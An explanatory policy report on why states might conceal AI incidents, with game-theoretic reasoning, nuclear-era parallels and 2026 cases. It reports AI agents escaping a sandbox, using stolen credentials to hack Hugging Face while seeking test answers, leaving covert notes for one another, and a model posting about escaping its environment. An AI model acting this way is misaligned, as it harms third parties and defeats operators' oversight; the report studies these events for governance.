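# Why a government might hide a dangerous AI incident from other states

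## What kinds of AI incident are at issue and what telling another state involves

A government fails to disclose an AI incident to other states when it knows of a serious accident, theft or discovery involving artificial intelligence (AI) and keeps it from their governments. States have hidden nuclear accidents, epidemics and military failures from one another before. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. These systems increasingly work for hours or days without a person directing each step, and they act over networks that cross borders. A failure in one country can therefore do damage in another before anyone there knows where it came from.

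A government that learns of such a failure has reasons to keep quiet. A warning may reveal to rivals how advanced its AI is or how poorly its companies guard it, and may invite them to take advantage of the incident. The government also has reasons to warn other states, especially when it needs foreign help to stop a system that is spreading. This report is about how states deal with other states, but companies matter because they are usually the first to know and because most of the evidence so far comes from them.

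### Loss of control, weight theft and capability surprise

A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, uses the term more strictly, for a still hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. A US Senate bill of September 2025, cited in the study, uses a much broader definition that includes a system merely working beyond its intended scope. Under the strict definition, a government could truthfully deny that it had lost control of anything while AI agents from its territory were still active on foreign networks.

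People abroad are in danger if the system can reach their computers, whether or not they have dealt with its developer. They can see effects such as logins with stolen passwords or altered web pages, but usually can't tell who or what caused them or whether anyone intended them.

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying, by an intruder or an insider, of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and use it against any country, so the theft endangers even states that had no part in it. Outsiders can observe very little, because copying leaves the original in place and a later attack with the stolen model may carry no mark of its origin. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem for the developer, which may detect the theft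 but cannot see the harm that follows elsewhere.

A capability surprise is the discovery that a system can do something important that its developers or government had not expected, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. It need not have hurt anyone. The new ability endangers anyone abroad who relies on a defence it can defeat, and the eventual attack may come from a different model once other developers catch up. Outsiders have nothing to observe until someone uses the ability, releases the model or publishes the finding.

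### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident of this kind with the fullest public record happened in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had switched off safeguards used in its public products. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no open route to the internet.

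The agents escaped on 8 July. In its August technical report, OpenAI traces the escape to a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a store of software packages that it ran for the agents. The agents then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the web and used these to search for material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some of it.

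OpenAI had seen signs earlier. Agents had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed both the notes and forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the same behaviour, and those on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Heavy agent activity brought Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, one day before the escape.

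Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. On 16 July, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, and that the company had logged more than 17,000 events and contacted law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The investigation that led to the answer did not begin until 19 July, after an alert about other agent activity inside OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own records contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies had to compare their records to establish that they were looking at the same event.

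The public learned the rest in stages. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, and a week later it said they had also used accounts on four other services. By 23 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The agents' message board became public at a security conference on 5 August. OpenAI's 37-page technical report followed on 26 August, along with a 91-page analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. A month later, OpenAI was notifying dozens more organisations, some of which run government websites, of unwanted activity by its models,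 according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

The break-in was a loss-of-control incident as defined here, because the agents acted outside their authorisation for twelve days before OpenAI began to contain them. It does not meet the stricter definition used by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, because OpenAI could shut the agents down once it looked, although it found and stopped one more version from the same model family as late as 29 July. The incident was also partly a capability surprise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" and predicts that many other models, including openly available ones, will soon have similar abilities.

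Both companies are American, so no government had to decide whether to warn another about the central event. The event is still relevant here because it shows, day by day, what the victim and the source of such an incident each know.

### Audience, content and timing

Disclosure here means one government telling another about an incident. It can be public or private, and full or partial, so a government has more options than telling everything or hiding everything.

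A government can announce an incident publicly, which informs allies, rivals and voters at once, or it can privately warn selected governments. Those may be only allies, or may include the rival whose networks are in danger. In 2026, companies often chose whom to tell and when. OpenAI reported an Artifactory flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, on 6 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and went public a day later. Even its full technical report identifies one affected firm only as "Organization 1".

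A government can also choose how much to tell. It can say only that something has happened. It can add technical signs, meaning the addresses, account names and stolen credentials that let a defender search its own systems for traces. Or it can give a full account of which model was involved, how it got out, what it can do and why it acted as it did. The technical signs give a defender much of what it needs, and in July they connected the two investigations.

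Outsiders need a full account to judge how worried to be about an incident and the intent behind it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that OpenAI's first notice left open, including how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models and how hard it was to stop them. Adrien Carreira could explain that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things" only after Hugging Face had completed its own technical study, which he helped to write (Fortune, 2026). But a fuller account also exposes more. On the day OpenAI published its long report, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

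An early warning lets other states protect themselves but may turn out to be wrong, while a late one is accurate but may be useless. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October 2026 that some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to hear at once. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that he was speaking after Australia had protested that OpenAI identified a June intrusion into a government health-statistics portal in August but did not notify it until 10 September. Where speed would hamper the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice straight away and a thorough report once the emergency is over.

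When OpenAI admitted its part, the victim had already gone public and called in the police, and it held records containing OpenAI's server address. OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway, so its admission is poor evidence of what a company or government would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

### The cost of an incident and the cost of admitting it

An AI incident does damage whether or not a government discloses it. For example, machines may need rebuilding, a thief may have a model's weights, or a model may have a dangerous ability. Disclosure brings further harms that arise only because others learn of the incident, such as scrutiny, claims for compensation, lost prestige, or a rival's decision to act on the news. Only these further harms can be a reason for silence, because hiding an incident doesn't undo the direct damage.

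A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let *A* be the cost of admitting the incident, *B* the benefit of speaking (foreign help, fewer misunderstandings), *p* the probability that others find out anyway, and *L* the extra penalty for having hidden it. Speaking leaves the government with *B* − *A*. Silence leaves it, on average, with −*p*(*A* + *L*). Silence is the better choice only if

(1 − *p*)*A* > *B* + *pL*.

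This condition omits damage already done, though *B* includes damage that a warning could still prevent. The model is crude, since it assumes that a government suffers the same loss, *A*, whether it confesses or is exposed by others. But it does show that an incident's severity is a poor guide to how tempted a government will be to hide it. A government may lose a great deal by admitting to a capability surprise that harmed nobody. The three kinds of event also differ in *p*. Victims of an escaped system notice the effects, so the secret is hard to keep, while a stolen file or a laboratory finding can stay hidden much longer.

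OpenAI's experience over the summer roughly illustrates each term. Because of the incident itself, the company had to rebuild a computing cluster and halt all work on the research model, though it reported no effect on customers' data. Admitting the incident brought public pressure within days for a fuller account, which Fortune covered in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also predicted questions about liability. According to Arnold and Llerena, as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information generally draw more scrutiny than those that do not.

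In a different episode, OpenAI's silence about an incident became a second story in the press. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. Alaska Native News' *‘Things Are Getting Even More Insane’* quotes a historian asking how much more the public did not know. OpenAI disputes that its agents hacked the site and denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

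### Reporting duties run from companies to their own regulators

The best-known laws on reporting AI incidents require companies to report to an authority at home or in the market where they operate, but do not oblige any government to warn another. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires notice of a "serious incident" within 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability) 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to inform a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses California's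 definition of such an incident.

These laws also leave out much of what a foreign government would want to know. Most of their triggers require actual harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of model weights counts only if harm has followed, and none of the definitions covers a capability surprise as such. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the state laws. The one trigger that needs no injury or damage applies only when a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI has conceded that neither it nor the wider field has a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour of this sort.

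States can share information about AI incidents with each other, and some have discussed arrangements for doing so, but they have little obligation to. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with outside countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. US and Chinese officials have discussed some kind of "notification system" for AI safety, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. The rules are stricter in public health, where the World Health Organization requires states to report certain diseases, including smallpox, regardless of the number of cases. Gomez and colleagues propose the same requirement for the theft of model weights and for a developer's loss of control over an AI system.

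Many governments would struggle to pass on a warning even if they wanted to. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of 24 countries by the China-based World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. For now, governments that want early notice ask the companies for it. Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said in October that his country and others had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately.

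### What evidence there is

There appears to be no publicly known case of a government hiding a loss-of-control incident, a theft of model weights or a capability surprise from another government. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because successful concealment leaves no public trace and AI systems able to cause such incidents are new.

The closest reports don't show a government hiding an incident of any of the three kinds. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* relays a CNN story, based on what sources told the network, that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 because of a false intelligence report written with a chatbot's help. Officers believed the chatbot's error, which is a failure of checking and not one of the three kinds. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect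 Opacity* points out that China's 2025 rules require serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported to the authorities, though not necessarily to the public. Beijing could therefore know of an incident that foreigners don't, but the rules aren't evidence that it has ever concealed one.

The case for expecting silence therefore rests on strategic reasoning, historical parallels and the company incidents of 2026, which are not equally strong. Strategic reasoning can show that a government has a motive for silence, but not how often that motive prevails. Historical parallels show governments acting on such motives, though with technologies that leave different physical traces. Fallout from a reactor drifts across borders, where foreign instruments can detect it, and copying a file releases nothing similar. The company incidents are recent and detailed, and they are the best guide to how an AI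 incident unfolds and what outsiders can see of it. They are a weaker guide to what a government would choose, because OpenAI answers to courts, customers and its own government, whereas a state has no regulator above it and may have to consider whether a rival will use force.

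## What a warning reveals about a state's AI capabilities and weaknesses

A state that warns another about an AI incident also gives away evidence about its own AI. Some of that evidence is in the warning's wording, and a careful reader can infer more from what it omits. A rival might use the evidence to catch up faster, to defend itself against an ability it hadn't known about, or to exploit the weakness behind the incident. The resulting harm to the state that gave the warning is part of *A*, the total harm it suffers by admitting the incident. The size of this part depends on how much the rival already knew.

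### What a rival can infer

If a state tells a rival that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory on its territory, the rival will want to know whether the agent was a product already on sale or a system unknown to outsiders. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in its account of the break-in at Hugging Face that an internal research model had carried out most of it.

Even a notice that doesn't describe the model is some evidence of a secret system. How strong it is depends on how often ordinary models escape. Say the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the state has a secret model far more capable than its public ones. It estimates that such a model would cause a reportable escape within a year with a probability of 10%, and that the public models alone would cause one with a probability of 1%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then raises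 the rival's 20% to

(0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 71%.

If public models alone had an 8% chance of causing an escape, the same notice would raise the probability of a secret system only to about 24%. These numbers are invented, but the principle is that a bare notice reveals less as escapes become common. By late September 2026 OpenAI was notifying dozens of organisations of unwanted activity by its models, so one more American notice would have been weak evidence of a secret system.

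The details of an escape also show what the system can do in real networks, which is often better evidence than a test score. A rival state can put its own best model in a similar sandbox and see whether it escapes. If it doesn't, that model is probably less capable than the one that did.

A warning about an AI incident is one of the best ways for rivals to measure a state's lead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary on whether the United States and China can follow each other's progress, warns that chips, data centres and computing power are unreliable guides to a state's capabilities, because a better algorithm can make up for a shortage of them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US policymakers with a model that had cost much less to develop than American ones. The commentary adds that a state that fears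 sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress. An honest warning about an escaped agent could undo that effort, because it describes something the system has actually done.

Technical details in a warning can show where the system runs. An agent connects from network addresses that belong to a company or data centre. Hugging Face's records, for example, contained the address of an OpenAI server. A rival considering an attack on the project could use the same information.

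A full account also identifies the safeguard that failed. If the flaw is still open, this helps anyone who wants to break into similar systems. Some weaknesses take longer to fix than software flaws. A foreign intelligence service might conclude from OpenAI's slow response to its agents' activity that a human intruder in the same network could also go unnoticed for weeks.

A recipient can learn from what a warning leaves out. The historian Michael Gordin, in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010) on the early nuclear arms race, said that whenever one side revealed a fact, the other asked why it had chosen that fact, why it was revealing it now and what it had left out. At the Potsdam Conference in 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon but avoided the word "atomic". Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies. *Contingencies of the early nuclear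 arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) points out that he therefore learned more than Truman had planned, including how little Truman wanted to tell him. A government that sends a partial AI warning runs the same risk if the recipient has a source inside the developer.

### The same escape in three notices

In the invented notices below, a government warns a rival about an agent that has left a company's test environment and entered computers abroad. A notice of the bare fact might read:

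> An AI agent operated by a company in our country has gained unauthorised access to computers abroad, possibly including yours. Nobody intended this. We are working to stop it.

A notice with technical signs would add:

> The agent connects from the four attached network addresses. It logs in to two software platforms with stolen passwords, and we attach the account names. The activity began on 3 March. Please search your records from that date and tell us what you find.

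A full account would continue:

> The agent runs on a model that its developer has not released. In tests, the model completes intrusions that take a skilled team several days. The agent left its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a package server, which the maker has not yet fixed. Monitoring software raised an alert nine days before anyone acted. The agent was looking for the answers to a test. The developer has shut down every copy in its own data centre, but we cannot rule out copies elsewhere.

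| Notice | What it gives away | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | An agent escaped and its developer couldn't stop it at once; perhaps a secret system exists | Put defenders on alert, ask questions, consider that strange activity may be an accident |
| Technical signs | Also the company or data centre behind the addresses, the accounts the agent took, and how long it was active before the warning | Search records, block the addresses, replace the stolen passwords, send back findings |
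| Full account | Also the model's level of ability, the safeguard that failed, a flaw that is still open and a slow response | Close the same flaw at home, judge how far the agent could get, judge intent, look for surviving copies |

The technical signs provide most of a warning's practical benefit and reveal little about the model. Much of what the full account adds, such as the test results and the missed alert, doesn't help a defender who has to act quickly. But a recipient that runs the same package server needs to know about the open flaw, and every recipient needs to know that copies may survive. A government could add those two points to the technical signs and leave out the rest, but it would then be telling a state with skilled hackers about a flaw that its own companies haven't yet fixed.

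### The disclosure dilemma

Sending only the bare fact of an incident is often an unsatisfactory way to avoid this problem, as the political scientists Carnegie and Carson explain in *Secrets in Global Governance*. They study governments that have information about whether a country is following international rules. Such a government faces a "disclosure dilemma" if sharing its evidence would help enforce the rules but would also let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the government. Carnegie and Carson call this harm "adaptation costs". For instance, if a government publishes an intercepted phone call, the people it was listening to may change how they communicate.

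They argue that if a government removes the sensitive details from a warning, the recipient often lacks the information it needs to act. The recipient also has little reason to trust an unsupported claim from a government with a stake in the outcome. As a result, they argue, governments usually disclose nothing.

Some of the evidence comes from individual cases. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publishing this information would help other countries act against the programme, but they withheld it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington published its intelligence on Soviet missiles and gained a great deal of diplomatic support. The CIA complained in a memorandum of March 1963 that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". An intelligence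 agency has its own reasons to call disclosure harmful, so the memorandum is better evidence of how officials thought than of how much the United States lost.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, also tested the argument more widely. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science website, they compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. States shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, after it became better able to keep their secrets. This suggests that they had previously withheld intelligence out of fear of exposure rather than indifference, though other changes in the same period may have contributed to the increase.

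Most of their cases concern a state that holds evidence against someone else, though they allow that the informed state can also be the one at fault. A state with an escaped agent would be reporting on itself. It gains nothing by incriminating itself, so it needs another reason to speak, such as getting foreign help. Other states may also accept more easily that the escape happened, because people believe a confession more readily than an accusation. A rival would still doubt assurances that nobody intended the escape and that the developer has stopped it, which only sensitive details can support.

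Carnegie and Carson also explain that a state loses little by disclosing information when the recipient can't adapt to it, for example because it couldn't build the new weapon it learns about, or when the facts are about to come out anyway. A state that warns others about an advanced model therefore loses little if the recipient has no comparable AI industry, and much more if the recipient is a close competitor. The United States and China are close competitors. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that America is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for alerting each other to dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive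 information.

### When the capability is the news

After a model escapes, a government can describe the danger without saying much about the model, but with a capability surprise, the capability itself is the danger. For example, a government that discovers a model can find unknown flaws in a common operating system can't usefully warn other states without revealing that the model can do this.

Even a one-sentence warning can show a rival that an AI capability is possible and save it years of doubt. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the American scientists working on the atomic bomb didn't know until about 1943 whether one could be built. After Hiroshima, Soviet scientists knew that it could. They also learned from the Smyth Report, the official American account of the bomb project, published in August 1945. Its editors had tried to include only what a well-equipped laboratory could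 discover within one or two years, but the report still showed the Soviets how large a programme they needed and which direction to take.

A government that issues a warning may also lose the use of the ability. If its intelligence agencies plan to enter foreign networks through flaws that the model finds, a rival that hears of the model will look for those flaws and repair them. Even an announcement without technical detail can make other states more afraid. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising one state's violations can make other states feel more threatened, so governments publicise them selectively. News of an unexpected AI ability could alarm rivals in the same way, even if the ability breaks no rule.

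A dangerous laboratory finding usually has no victims whose harm would force a government to disclose it, so the government can delay a warning. If it does warn another state, that state has only its word to go on, and a convincing demonstration would reveal still more. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing may not help much with such findings. Triolo expects a notification when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. A laboratory finding involves neither. A category described by Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, comes closer because it covers accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research.

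Some governments would prefer to advertise a new ability, since a weapon can't deter states that don't know about it. But the Soviet Union chose not to announce its first atomic bomb test in 1949.

### The Soviet atomic test of August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan and told no other government. Five days later, a US weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive traces on its filters. Burr (2009) describes what followed in an edited collection of declassified documents. The American detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. This time Washington sent up more planes and alerted the British, who collected their own samples. Laboratories analysed the debris, found that it came from a plutonium bomb surrounded by a layer of uranium, and dated the test to within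 a few days. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, and one of its papers repeated that estimate as late as 20 September.

On 23 September, Truman announced that the government had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union (Truman Library, 1949). Schweber and colleagues write that he wanted to speak before Moscow did, because a Soviet announcement would have made the United States look unaware. He gave neither the date of the test nor the method of detection, but he still revealed an American capability, because Soviet leaders hadn't known that Washington had a system for detecting nuclear tests. They later learned how it worked from spies at the British Embassy. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that when US officials issued a further statement, apparently about a later Soviet test, they refused to give details on grounds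 of national security.

TASS, the Soviet news agency, replied on 25 September without admitting to a test. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held*, TASS said that large construction projects across the country required heavy blasting "with the latest technical means", which might have attracted attention abroad. It added that the Soviet Union had known the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947. The Russian and English versions differed slightly, so it was unclear whether Moscow was claiming to have had a finished bomb by then. Sources in Washington didn't believe the 1947 claim. They thought American instruments would have detected an earlier explosion, and they suspected propaganda. Moscow did not officially confirm the test until 1951.

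Historians offer two explanations for Moscow's silence about its nuclear test. Burr, who draws on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, writes that Moscow didn't want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear work. According to Schweber and colleagues, Gordin argues that Moscow never planned to announce the test because giving an enemy such information went against the secretive habits of Stalin's state. Both can be true. If a government is silent for strategic reasons, it should speak once it has more to gain from being feared than from being underestimated, but a government that is secretive by habit may stay silent even then.

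The silence also hid Soviet weakness. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the Soviets had used up their only bomb in the test, and Burr writes that they had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951. TASS claimed that the Soviet Union had had the secret since 1947, which encouraged foreigners to imagine a longer head start than Moscow had. In October 1949 the US Air Force estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to targets in the north-western United States, but this estimate was far from accurate.

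Moscow was right to expect an American reaction. In January 1950 Truman announced an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In April the policy paper NSC 68 called for massive military spending, which Burr says was the outcome the Soviets had hoped to avoid. Gordin is more cautious about how much the test itself changed. He says it gave a strong new argument to people such as the physicist Edward Teller, who had wanted such measures for some time. In a symposium on Gordin's book, Schweber and Wellerstein think that even he gives the test too much weight.

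The case is good evidence that a government will hide a new capability because it fears how a rival will respond, but Moscow kept its secret for only 25 days. An AI capability leaves no debris in the air, so a government today could expect its secret to last longer, at least until another developer made the same discovery. The comparison is limited because the test was a planned success and no foreign government needed a warning to protect itself from it.

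### How much is already public: Claude Mythos Preview

A warning can only give away information that a state's rivals don't already have, and in 2026 they could read a great deal about the most capable models. In April Anthropic, a US developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also published a long system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks.

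The British government's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute also disclosed that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

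*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that weeks later, in May, a newer version of the model finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The institute also publishes estimates of how fast models are improving. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months.

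Outsiders could also estimate the size of Anthropic's lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Anthropic also disclosed failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the system card describes earlier versions of the model taking unauthorised actions. In one case, the model got out of a restricted environment and posted about its success on public websites.

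Beijing would have learned nothing new that May if Washington had privately told it that an American model could take over a small, poorly defended corporate network. Fear of revealing capabilities is a weak reason to stay silent about an incident involving a model like this, though a government whose real worry was embarrassment might still use it as an excuse.

### Internal, military and unreleased systems

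Companies publish such findings about models they have decided to announce. Developers have every model for some time before announcing it, and an incident during that time could reveal it. After the Hugging Face break-in, a warning about GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed little because the model was already on sale, but a warning about the internal research model would have revealed that it existed and what it could do.

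Public test results at first led some observers to conclude wrongly that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that some of the tests had used an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and not the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Other tests were too easy to show a difference. An incident involving the stronger version could have revealed its abilities to a foreign government sooner than the benchmarks did. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but Epoch AI couldn't tell from the public evidence how much better it was at finding them, because the companies using it had also spent far more on the search.

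The reply is probably even stronger for military and intelligence systems, although it rests on incentives rather than documented cases. A government that builds such a system has no customers to inform and can classify its test results. Rivals may not know that the system exists, what it is for or which networks it can enter, so they could learn something important from even a notice without details. The government may also find accidents with these systems easiest to keep quiet, since it doesn't have to persuade a company to stay silent.

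Unrepaired software flaws are sensitive whichever model is involved. An attacker can't work out from public details of a model's abilities which package server has such a flaw this week. But that information loses most of its value once the maker has repaired the flaw and users have installed the update. Protecting it can justify leaving one paragraph out of a warning for some days or weeks, but not hiding the escape.

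## Why a state may keep a detected theft of model weights secret

If a government announced that it had detected a theft of model weights, the thief would learn that its operation had been discovered, and perhaps how. The announcement would tell the thief little about the model, which it can already run and test. Secrecy therefore protects the state's counterintelligence, the work of detecting and frustrating foreign spies, more than its AI.

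A government that keeps the theft secret also leaves its allies and uninvolved rivals unaware that a copy exists, although the thief could use the model against any of them. Some reasons for secrecy apply only to the thief, so the government could still tell an ally privately, while others are reasons not to tell the ally.

### Hiding the discovery from the thief

How much a government has to protect depends on how it learned of the theft. If a developer's monitoring software detected a large transfer of data, announcing the theft reveals little beyond the existence of a fairly ordinary alarm. But if the government learned of it from an intercepted message, or from an agent inside the intelligence service that carried it out, an announcement could expose the source. Few people in that service would have known about the theft, so the service would start searching for the leak among them, and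 the government could lose a source of much other intelligence.

Spies may well be the first to learn of a theft by a state, because developers' own defences are probably too weak to stop or even notice one. A 2024 study by RAND, a US research organisation, covers 38 distinct methods of attack and five levels of security for protecting weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that level 1 is for defending against amateurs, level 3 against organised criminals or disloyal insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker estimates that most frontier developers are finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. This is an informed guess, because companies don't publish their levels, and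 it may be out of date.

If the intruder is still in the network, investigators can watch to see which files the intruder opens, where they are sent and whether an employee is helping. They may also find other companies that the same group has entered. An announcement would end this surveillance, but continuing it is risky because the intruder may finish copying the weights in the meantime.

A government also needs time to find out what the thief has. A thief who reached the weights may also have taken the techniques and know-how behind better models, and the weights themselves reveal some of the techniques that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with know-how, which is also in documents, conversations and researchers' heads. The study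 identifies 44 ways to steal such know-how, and experts who took part thought that human spying and careless staff gave attackers of every level a good chance of success. An early announcement could understate the loss and prompt an insider to destroy the evidence.

A thief who believes the theft went unnoticed will probably return by the same route, where the victim can leave false material. For example, a developer could plant a model with a hidden defect or a training method that wastes months of work. This plan depends more than any other on the thief's ignorance, so the government has a strong reason to tell as few people as possible, even among its allies.

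### Hiding the theft from other rivals and from allies

Once a model has been copied, others can steal it from the thief as well as from the developer. A state or criminal group that can't get into the developer's network may be able to get into the thief's, or to bribe someone who works for the thief, but it will only try if it knows about the copy. This is a reason to avoid a public announcement, but hardly a reason to keep the news from an ally that has no wish to steal the model.

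An ally that has contributed intelligence, staff or research to a joint project may contribute less once it learns that the project has leaked. It may also pass the news on unintentionally, and if the thief has an agent in the ally's intelligence service, the thief will learn that the theft was detected. But the ally's networks may be among the thief's first targets, so a government that keeps quiet in order to protect the partnership risks damaging it far more if the ally later finds out.

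### Venona and Klaus Fuchs

The Venona project is a well-documented case of governments protecting the source that revealed a theft. Most of the details here come from *VENONA* (Hatch, 2022), written by the historian of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency. During the Second World War, American censors received copies of all international telegrams, including those that Soviet diplomats and spies sent to Moscow. The Soviets encrypted these with one-time pads, sets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if the sender uses each page only once. They used some pages twice, probably because of wartime pressure. US Army codebreakers discovered the mistake and by 1946 could read parts of the messages. They eventually read about 2,000 of some 8,000 KGB messages and about 500 of some 7,000 from Soviet military intelligence.

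The messages contained clues to the identity of Soviet sources, including some in the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme. The law barred the Army from police work, so the Army brought in the FBI on the condition that it never reveal that the messages had been solved or use them in court. The FBI could use them only as leads and had to find other evidence. Surveillance of Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee identified from the decrypts, turned up nothing. Investigators then wrote a fake but believable secret document, planted it where she would find it, and arrested her in March 1949 as she passed on what she believed were secrets.

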